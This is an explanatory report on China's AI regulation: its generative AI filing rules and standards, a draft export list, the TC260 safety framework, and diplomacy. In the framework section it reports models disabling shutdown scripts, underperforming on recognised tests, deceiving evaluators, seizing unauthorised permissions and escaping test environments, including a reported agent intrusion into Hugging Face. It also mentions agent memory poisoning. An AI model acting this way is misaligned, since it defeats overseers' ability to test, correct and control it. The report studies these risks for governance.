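# China's binding domestic rules for frontier AI and its part in international AI governance forums

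## How AI rules are made in China and which international forums it joins

China wrote binding rules for AI earlier than most countries. Its cyberspace regulator issued the first major set in December 2021, covering the algorithms that choose what people see online, and added rules on synthetic media and chatbots within the next two years. Chinese officials also attend most large international meetings on AI safety. In July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of a new intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

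China's binding AI rules mostly govern what public AI services say and what AI technology leaves the country. Export controls have covered algorithms since 2020, and since October 2026 companies have also had to register exports of a much wider range of AI technology. In diplomacy, Chinese leaders also talk about the danger of losing control of AI altogether. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese documents on that danger have so far been mainly guidance, which companies can ignore without a penalty.

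Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. Severe risks are loss of human control over these systems and AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear or major cyber attacks. A requirement is binding if Chinese law or regulation imposes it and an authority can enforce it with a refusal, an order or a penalty.

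The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, notes this double meaning in the name of the self-assessment report that developers must send to the regulator. An *anquan* assessment of a chatbot may cover banned political content or leaked personal data but not weapons. The word can also cover severe risks. In July 2024 a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*, and the official study materials listed it alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, counted this among the strongest public signs that the top leadership worried about AI safety. Translating *anquan* as only "safety" or only "security" can therefore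 make a Chinese rule look more or less concerned with severe risks than it is.

### From laws to pledges

Chinese authorities put out AI rules in at least eight forms, and the force of a text depends heavily on its form.

Laws rank highest. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, or its Standing Committee adopts them, and the president promulgates them. A company that breaks the Cybersecurity Law can face correction orders, suspension of its business and fines, which since January 2026 can reach 10 million yuan. The article on AI that legislators added to that law in 2025 commits the state to support research and strengthen risk monitoring, but places no specific duties on developers. China has no dedicated AI law, but the State Council, roughly the country's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would prepare one.

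The State Council issues administrative regulations, the next form down. *AI laws and regulation in China*, an inventory by the law firm CMS, lists none devoted to AI. However, the older regulations on importing and exporting technology still matter. Together with the Foreign Trade Law, they are the basis for the government's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. A company that ignores the list risks fines, confiscation of its earnings and, in serious cases, prosecution.

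Most of the rules that Chinese AI developers deal with day to day are measures issued by one or more ministries. The best known are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the cyberspace regulator and six other bodies issued in 2023. Ministries have little power to set fines themselves, since a 2021 State Council notice caps such fines at 100,000 yuan in most cases. The generative AI measures therefore refer violations to higher laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where no higher law applies, the authorities can warn a company, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the fault and, if it refuses, suspend the service. The bigger threat is to market access, because a company must complete a filing with the regulator before it launches a public chatbot.

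Standards are either mandatory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. The national standardisation authorities issue the mandatory ones, and a company may not sell or provide a product or service that fails them. One example is GB 45438, on labelling AI-generated content. According to CMS, recommended standards are not binding in principle, but companies commonly use them as a reference for compliance. A regulator can make a recommended standard much more binding in practice by checking applications against it. The main example is GB/T 45654, on the basic security of generative AI services, which grew out of a technical document that a standards committee published in February 2024.

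The State Council, the Party's Central Committee and groups of ministries issue policy opinions and guidelines, which guide officials more than companies. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes a recent one, in which the State Council's General Office encourages firms, without legally requiring them, to set up a buffer period before AI displaces their staff. Opinions can also be the first sign of binding rules. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and within two years the cyberspace regulator had issued binding rules on both.

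Technical frameworks classify risks and suggest countermeasures but carry no penalty. One example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee first issued in 2024. Industry pledges are the weakest form of rule. In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, and a company that breaks them risks at most damage to its reputation.

This ranking reflects legal force, not how quickly rules take effect. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export list. The additions were a draft open for comment until 15 November, but the announcement immediately required exporters to register exports of those technologies, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future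 of Chinese AI* (2026) found no such interim registration duty in earlier revisions of the list. Ministries can evidently bind companies within a day, while the promised AI law has been in preparation for more than three years.

### Who writes the rules

Sheehan's account of how the early rules came about is still the most detailed. A change such as the arrival of ChatGPT sets off a debate among scholars, journalists and companies, within limits set by Xi's stated priorities and Party ideology. The cyberspace regulator then drafts a text, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and has those ministries co-sign it so that they will help enforce it. Outsiders can influence the result. Reporting on the dangerous schedules of food couriers led to protections for workers in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Tencent, the internet company, popularised the bland term "deep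 synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the regulator adopted it.

Chinese draft rules can change substantially before they take effect, so they are weak evidence of what the final rules will require. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that no language model could meet. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) records that, after a lively public debate, the regulator issued a significantly less restrictive text, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

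These bodies recur throughout the subject:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of public AI services. Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, including investment in data centres.
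- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and oversees ethics guidelines.
- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports and takes part in trade talks with the United States.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI talks.
- The Ministry of State Security covers intelligence and state-security risks. Its minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).
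- TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, writes the main AI safety standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, supplies technical experts who have worked closely with the CAC on AI rules.

None of them owns the problem of severe risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, finds no Chinese body that both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority across these domains. The foreign ministry is the clearest case of the mismatch: it can agree to principles abroad, but it lacks the rank and the technical staff to direct the CAC, MIIT or the NDRC at home. A promise made in Geneva or Shanghai thus has no automatic route into a domestic rule. (The same analysis describes a similar gap between expertise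 and authority in Washington.)

The balance among these bodies is also shifting. Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC, whose core business is online content, could keep its lead once regulation moved to other parts of AI. Events in autumn 2026 partly support his view. The commerce and science ministries issued the export rules, and an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, announced on 3 November that China was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI (凤凰网, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*, 2026). However, Wang announced plans rather than a draft law, and the CAC still controls the launch of public services.

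### The forums

Most of China's international record on AI governance comes from a few forums. The AI summits, a series of government meetings, began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology attended the Paris summit. China favours the United Nations as the main venue for global AI rules, and it backs resolutions there and takes part in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is China's annual event in Shanghai, which it uses for both trade and diplomacy. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the intergovernmental body of the July 2026 agreement, which the NPC Standing Committee ratified on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

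The fifth forum is China's talks with the United States. The two governments first held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it lapsed when the administration changed in Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they resumed talks in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations. Later that month, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed to a standing dialogue, with the next round in November, and to a channel for AI incidents.

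### What a binding frontier safety rule would contain

Two foreign laws serve as comparisons for China's rules. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this class. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

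California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The two laws differ in strictness, since the European one requires testing while the Californian one mostly holds developers to their own plans. Both identify frontier models by size, impose duties about severe risks, and let an authority punish breaches. China has some of these elements. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft export list would cover core technology for models trained on "important data" with at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.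 This size threshold would apply to transfers abroad but not to domestic releases.

Ng pointed out in 2024 that the CAC could act without waiting for a new law, by adding a question to the self-assessment developers already have to send it, such as one about help with biological weapons. The legal tools for a frontier safety rule have therefore existed since at least 2023, so slow legislation alone does not easily explain their limited use for that purpose.

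### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | The CAC and three other bodies issue rules on recommendation algorithms | Sheehan |
| June 2023 | The State Council announces work on an AI law | Sheehan |
| 15 August 2023 | The Interim Measures for generative AI take effect | DigiChina |
| May 2024 | China and the United States hold a first AI dialogue in Geneva | Asia Society |
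| September 2024 | TC260 issues the first AI Safety Governance Framework | Asia Society |
| February 2025 | Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA, a network for AI safety | Asia Society |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai | People's Daily Online |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits the United States; the two governments agree to an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Xinhua |
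| 16 October 2026 | Announcement No. 48 proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies and starts interim registration | Akin |
| 3 November 2026 | The NDRC says that China is speeding up AI legislation | 凤凰网 |
| 6 November 2026 | The NPC Standing Committee ratifies the WAICO agreement | Xinhua |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen | Global Times |

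## The binding rules: public AI services, labelled content and exports

The Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services that a company offers to the public in China. They do not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, however capable it is.

Only some public services face the full procedure. Article 17 requires a provider to register its model and pass a security assessment before launch if the model has "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The phrase refers to the power to shape what large numbers of people think or do, and a general-purpose chatbot is the obvious case. Because the duty depends on a service's influence on the public, it covers a weak chatbot with a large audience but not a much stronger model that stays in a laboratory. The European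 and Californian laws start from training compute, which is a closer proxy for what a model can do.

To file, a company first checks its training data and the model's answers against the regulator's criteria and submits the results to the CAC in a self-assessment report. The CAC then reviews the report and runs its own tests on the model, and the company can launch the service only if the CAC is satisfied. Although this is formally a registration, it works as a licence in practice, and The Straits Times calls it a licensing regime.

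Article 4 sets out the main requirements a provider has to show it meets. The model must uphold core socialist values (the official list of political and moral principles) and must not discriminate. The provider must compete fairly, respect individual rights and make the service adequately transparent and reliable.

### What the standard tests

Article 4 is too general to test a model against. The April 2025 national standard GB/T 45654-2025 turns it into specific checks, from the collection of training data to monitoring after launch. Zhang and colleagues count 31 risk categories in the standard, covering content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability of service. These areas follow Article 4 almost point by point.

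The standard's numerical limits cover how much unlawful material the training data may contain and how often the model must give acceptable answers to a bank of test questions. The standard also covers whether the model refuses too few or too many questions, because a model that refused every question would never produce banned content but would be useless.

Suppose a company submits a chatbot that declines to write banned political slogans, gives men and women the same career advice, does not reveal personal data, and answers ordinary questions about Chinese history and government. If its training data is clean enough, it should pass. The company then retrains the model to be more cautious, and it starts refusing the ordinary history questions too. The new version can fail for refusing too much, even though it produces less banned content than the old one.

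Suppose the original chatbot can also guide a user with little training through the steps of making a virus more contagious. None of the five areas covers help with weapons. An assessor might still treat a particular answer as unlawful content, and the company would then have to block it. But blocking an answer doesn't measure the ability behind it, and the model could keep that ability and pass. A model that can copy itself to another server or deceive its operators could also keep those abilities and pass.

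Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that the domestic rules as a whole mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they argue that regulators should add mandatory evaluations for catastrophic risks. They are fairly optimistic that this will happen because they take the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to set capability-based requirements. The thresholds show that the CAC will delay a product over a test score, an important precedent, but banned content is much easier to test for than dangerous capabilities. Trained reviewers with a list of questions can judge whether an answer is acceptable, whereas an evaluation of biological risk needs biologists and a way to measure how much the model adds to what a user could find without it.

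### Labels, companions and the Cybersecurity Law

Other binding rules also concern what the public sees. Providers must label AI-generated content, and the mandatory standard GB 45438 specifies how. Since 15 July 2026, separate rules have applied to services that imitate a human companion. Labels can make some fraud harder, and the companion rules can protect users who grow attached to a chatbot, but neither set of rules is aimed at loss of control or AI help with weapons.

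The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law comes closer in subject matter, but it places no specific duties on developers. It covers monitoring, AI risk assessment and security oversight, and it endorses using AI for cybersecurity.

### The draft export list

China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports dates from 2001. China added entries on algorithms in 2020, after the United States threatened to ban TikTok if its owner kept the US business, according to The Straits Times. The catalogue was last revised in July 2025. According to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the revision added several battery technologies and reflected China's confidence that it leads the world in them.

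The draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI technologies that the draft would prohibit from export and 17 that it would restrict, meaning exporters would need a licence. The table follows the descriptions in Akin and The Straits Times.

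| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | AI that generates and alters malicious code, above set thresholds, and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
| Training data | Models offered as services after training on "core data" | Models offered as services after training on "important data" |
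| Agents | High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, such as defence | Agents above set thresholds for planning, collaboration, tool use or game-theoretic decisions |
| Synthetic media | Systems that verify authenticity in China's cross-border data flows, with at least 95% accuracy and recall | Detectors with at least 98% accuracy and recall; advanced techniques for hiding data in images and video |
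| Frontier models | None | Core technology of models that meet a compute, size or ranking test |
| Speech and language | None | Voiceprint recognition and translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages, above set thresholds |
| Chips | None | Design technology for AI chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or with 2.5D or 3D packaging, and for certain memory chips |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for connecting and managing more than 10,000 AI accelerator cards |

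The two data categories come from China's data security rules. Core data is information whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or public order. Important data is a lower grade. The cyberspace regulator defines it broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

A company could thus need a licence to send a model abroad even if the training data stayed in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this control would come on top of the existing rules on sending data abroad. The draft exempts a model from the important-data entry if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data. If the ministries count in tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes), a model trained on 35 trillion tokens could include about 35 billion tokens of important data.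 The company would also have to show that the data did not substantially improve research capability in the relevant field's core technologies, that it took security measures and that the model does not reproduce the data. A separate exemption covers important data that the public can lawfully obtain.

### The tests for frontier models

The frontier-model entry covers much more than finished weights, the trained parameters of a model. It also includes key checkpoints, which are saved versions from the course of training, as well as source code, architecture designs and techniques for faster training or inference. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of the following tests:

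- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

Meeting any one of the tests is enough, and none of them depends on the training data. The Straits Times combined the parameter test with the important-data entry, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate. If they were combined, a company could escape the parameter test by avoiding important data.

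The compute threshold has American precedents. ChinaTalk (2026) traces the same figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to a US export rule of January 2025, which the government rescinded four months later. California's SB 53 uses it too. Citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the threshold as of 20 October 2026. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

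By the same estimates, four Chinese models already fall under the parameter test, with more than 2 trillion parameters each: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion.

Some arithmetic shows how a model can be far over one limit and far under the other. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Take a hypothetical model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, and train it on 35 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

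6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

This is well below 10^26, and the company would need to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach that limit. If the same model used all its parameters for every token, the total would be about five times the limit. Developers who are short of computing power and use only some of a model's parameters for each token would therefore reach the parameter limit before the computing limit. As ChinaTalk notes, the parameter test has an obvious weakness, because developers choose how many parameters a model has and could stop just short of 2 trillion.

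The ranking test is the hardest to predict. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but none is named. The rankings could cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. A cheap, popular model could therefore need a licence because of its usage, even if it is not among the most capable. Read literally, the draft could also require a licence for a model because it is one of the ten safest in the world. The test uses the model's rank at the time of export, so the same model might need a licence one month and not the next.

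Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives an example of the uncertainty. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run more efficiently. It is a technique for faster inference rather than a model, but it supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which then topped the usage ranking on the platform OpenRouter. If the ministries accept OpenRouter as a ranking body, DeepInfer could count as the core technology of a top-ten model. Colville says only that the wording leaves this question open.

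### What counts as an export

A company can earn money from a model abroad without sending the model there. The commerce ministry accordingly asks whether restricted technology itself moves from China to a place outside it. Its question-and-answer statement, which the technology news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), leads to different results for the same restricted model:

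| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of model technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | Not an export of model technology |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |
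| Publishes the technology as open source | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The older rules were vague on this point. A 2025 law-firm note, Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, warned that letting foreigners call an algorithm remotely might itself be a technology export. The ministry's answer removes that worry for restricted models, if the final rules keep it.

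Selling a company can also count as a technology export. The interim registration duty, discussed below, already applies when a foreign entity becomes the owner or controller of technology in China. Local commerce offices had disagreed about whether buying shares was a technology export, according to the same law-firm note. ChinaTalk connects the new wording with Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a security review led by the NDRC. Under the revised catalogue, the commerce ministry could require an export licence for a similar sale, even if the seller had moved to Singapore.

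### Open-weight models and automatic licences

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the draft's treatment of open release matters more than any threshold. The draft controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new releases of restricted technology, the ministry promises "automatic licences", which it says would let companies export essentially as soon as they report.

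Automatic licences would also be available for joint research that uses foreign resources, for having chips made abroad and for work on international standards. The ministry promises extra help with exports between WAICO members for joint capacity building, technology sharing or rule-making. The draft would thus give WAICO, China's new international organisation, a practical role in China's domestic export controls, although the ministry has not explained what the help would be.

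China has no procedure yet for automatic technology licences, so Colville looks to the nearest precedent, the automatic licences it has used for imports of goods since 2004. These usually take ten working days, a wait that would inconvenience a developer but hardly stop a release. He expects open-source releases to continue much as before and thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor them. However, he points out that the ministries could use the same mechanism to delay or block a release if their priorities changed. Ordinary open-source releases need no one's permission, so requiring a licence would be a real change even if it were always granted.

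The relief does not extend to prohibited technologies. For example, a developer who had built a tool for generating malicious code that met the thresholds would get no automatic licence under the draft to publish it. The controls would not apply to the tool at all if it were already public.

### The stated safety grounds

The commerce ministry justifies the AI entries partly by citing severe risks, such as malicious-code technology that non-state actors or hostile organisations could use against critical infrastructure, defence industries or core government systems. It also says the controls should keep AI under human control and guard against its uncontrolled spread. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the draft in state media, relies on the same malicious-code example.

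The cyber entry supports this account. Colville reports that it covers AI with high success rates at generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from sandboxes (closed environments for testing software) and replicating itself. Researchers who discuss loss of control worry about a system that can escape and copy itself. No other rule in this section comes as close to a test for a severe risk. The draft's biomedical part would also prohibit exporting technology for "gain-of-function" changes to pathogens, which can make them more dangerous, though that entry is not about AI.

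As a safety measure, though, the draft has large gaps. It would stop a company from sending dangerous technology abroad, but not from building it or releasing it inside China. Vulnerability-discovery tools, which attackers can use as well as defenders, are only restricted, so a company could apparently release one to everyone under an automatic licence. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through an interface. This exception is easier to defend on safety grounds, because a provider that keeps the weights can monitor its customers and cut them off, which is impossible after an open release.

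The ministry's safety argument fits the entry on cyber capabilities well but fits most of the list poorly, because many of the other entries have little to do with misuse. The controls on memory-chip design, for example, would not obviously prevent any accident or attack. According to ChinaTalk, the entries on frontier models, chips and clusters appear mainly to protect intellectual property, while those on training data, cyber capabilities and minority languages appear mainly to protect state security. The entries on agents and detectors of AI-generated content fall in between. ChinaTalk adds that Xi does not separate the two aims, citing a 2020 speech in which he treated the protection of intellectual property as a matter of national security.

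### What is in force in December 2026

The ministries do not appear to have adopted the final list by early December 2026. After comments closed on 15 November, Global Times wrote that the consultation had concluded but still described the additions as proposed. Two law-firm articles from December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), also describe the list as a draft. Both seem to have been written before the consultation ended, so they are weaker evidence of the list's status in December.

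The previous revision gives a rough idea of the timing. The ministry opened that consultation on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the revised catalogue took effect about six and a half months later, on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI list would take effect in late April 2027. A single precedent is weak evidence, and the ministries have already departed from this one by starting registration immediately.

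Only the registration requirement binds companies now. They must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let it come under foreign control, and the ministry can add further cases. Exports that were under way but incomplete on 16 October must also be registered. According to *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong financial news agency 經濟通, companies must state the technology's sender, recipient, destination and intended use, and the value of the export.

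The ministry leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is on the list. A test such as "global top ten" is difficult for a company's lawyers to apply. It is also unclear whether an open-source release requires registration. ChinaTalk notes that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release or to sharing code within a corporate group. Akin also considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

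Registration is much weaker than the controls it precedes. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that it is separate from the licence and does not mean that a technology is already prohibited or restricted. For now, a company that wants to export an AI technology marked for prohibition has to register it. The draft does not yet forbid the export, although the existing catalogue or another law might.

### Duties on paper and licences in practice

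Practice can differ widely from the catalogue's text, as an older entry shows. Since 2020, companies have needed a licence to export technology for personalised recommendations. According to the Mondaq note, the wording could cover algorithms that many internet companies use every day. In theory, such a company must apply to the provincial commerce department, pass a technical review and obtain a letter of intent before it signs a contract. After signing, it must apply again for the licence itself.

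Yet the law firm behind the note knew of few cases in which the authorities had formally reviewed a company's application for this kind of licence. Companies more often registered their exports as unrestricted technology, which they can do after a contract takes effect. The firm blames unclear technical parameters, opaque approval procedures and companies' poor understanding of the rules. It also suspects that the authorities consider a company's fame, market share and influence on public opinion as well as its technology, which would explain why the same entry could matter a great deal for TikTok but hardly at all for a smaller app.

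The authorities do not publish their licensing decisions, so outsiders cannot count refusals or tell whether small exporters ignore the rule. The Manus case is little help, because the government stopped that sale through a security review rather than by refusing an export licence.

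## Guidance on severe risks and the laws being drafted

China's guidance covers most of the severe risks that its binding rules leave out. The most comprehensive guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024. The latest edition covers models that deceive their testers and agents that start cyber attacks on their own. The framework is not binding, so it matters mainly because regulators may later adopt parts of it.

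### Three editions of the safety framework

The first edition appeared on 9 September 2024. TC260 wrote it to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which reproduces the committee's English text. The second edition followed on 15 September 2025. TC260 released the third on 14 September 2026, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped to write it under the CAC's guidance.

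| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future | A possible future, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Also a present defect, with reported cases |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Both, briefly | More on how models pass on weapons knowledge | A separate category for cyber attacks |
| Open-weight models | Flaws that spread when developers reuse a model | Also criminals who train malicious models | Also safeguards that users can remove |
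| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and an appendix |
| Grading of risks | General call for grading | Three factors | The same three factors, five levels |
| Advice to developers | Separate advice for developers, providers and users | Advice for the whole life cycle | Life-cycle advice, plus outside checks |
| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |

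The framework's treatment of loss of control has changed most. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 edition said nobody could rule out that AI would one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles and suggested remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) mentions circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision.

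TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some severe risks as current problems. Its list of ordinary model defects, which starts with made-up answers, now includes taking permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A text box cites industry reports of models changing or disabling their shutdown script, recognising a test and deliberately performing worse, and breaking out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box names no company, but the last description fits the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

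These cases also make testing before launch less reliable, because a regulator that relies on it may approve a model that hides an ability whenever it recognises a test. TC260 notes that such behaviour casts doubt on safety evaluations. The preface also raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it.

Yet the same document makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance. On catastrophic risks, its opening principles contain only a promise to "actively study" common guidelines. TC260 now describes the danger much more concretely than it did in 2024, but its recommendations have changed less.

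### Misuse and open weights

The first edition warned that AI could help people without expert training to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second explained that this could happen because models absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses in training, and can look up outside documents while answering a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Sheehan and Singer, this explanation was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb such knowledge during training.

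The quoted countermeasure is to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. This would probably help, but a model could still find a dangerous protocol online and explain it to a beginner. A developer would also need to test the finished system with its search tools switched on.

The 2026 edition covers cyber attacks much more fully. Attackers can now direct complex operations in ordinary language, and defences that look for known patterns may fail against attacks that keep changing. TC260 adds a third danger, that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to break into another system because that helps it finish.

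Biological risk also had official attention just before the release. The 10 September 2026 headline of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. Other parts of the government have been more selective. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that China's official white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address other AI-driven weapons or cyber risks.

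Open-weight models are a delicate subject for Chinese regulators because most leading Chinese developers release them. Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. It covered flaws that spread from one model to everything built on it, and criminals who turn a published model into a malicious one. Its only countermeasure was to assess more rigorously how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it would do little to stop criminals from deliberately making a model dangerous.

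The main problem with open release, which the 2026 edition identifies, is that users can remove or weaken a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall or repair every copy. TC260 says closed models carry a different kind of risk, because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. Both criticisms are fair, though open release is the bigger problem for misuse.

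The framework's idea of a safety risk also extends well beyond accidents and misuse. In the 2026 edition, TC260 lists "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software as one of AI's inherent risks. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a Korean commentary, calls this the most notable entry in the document and adds that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A foreign negotiator who reads the title as "AI safety" could miss that the framework uses *anquan* in its widest sense.

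### Agents, grading and advice to companies

The 2026 edition gives agents their own category for the first time. TC260 divides the risks into identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. For example, an attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory can distort its decisions long afterwards.

An appendix sets out how to manage an agent from start to finish. According to OhmyNews, each agent should get its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. Most of these steps are standard practice in computer security, but they would also limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, whatever the cause.

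The grading system considers how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Including intelligence distinguishes it from the binding filing procedure, which depends on a service's influence on the public. A powerful model with few users could in principle get a high grade. However, TC260 leaves it to each sector's regulators to turn the grades into rules, and a hospital regulator, for example, may have little reason to be concerned about a model that hospitals don't use.

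The 2024 edition went further and recommended registration for AI systems whose computing power and reasoning ability pass a certain threshold, or that serve particular industries. European and Californian law identify frontier models in a similar way. More than two years later, China's only compute threshold is in the draft export list.

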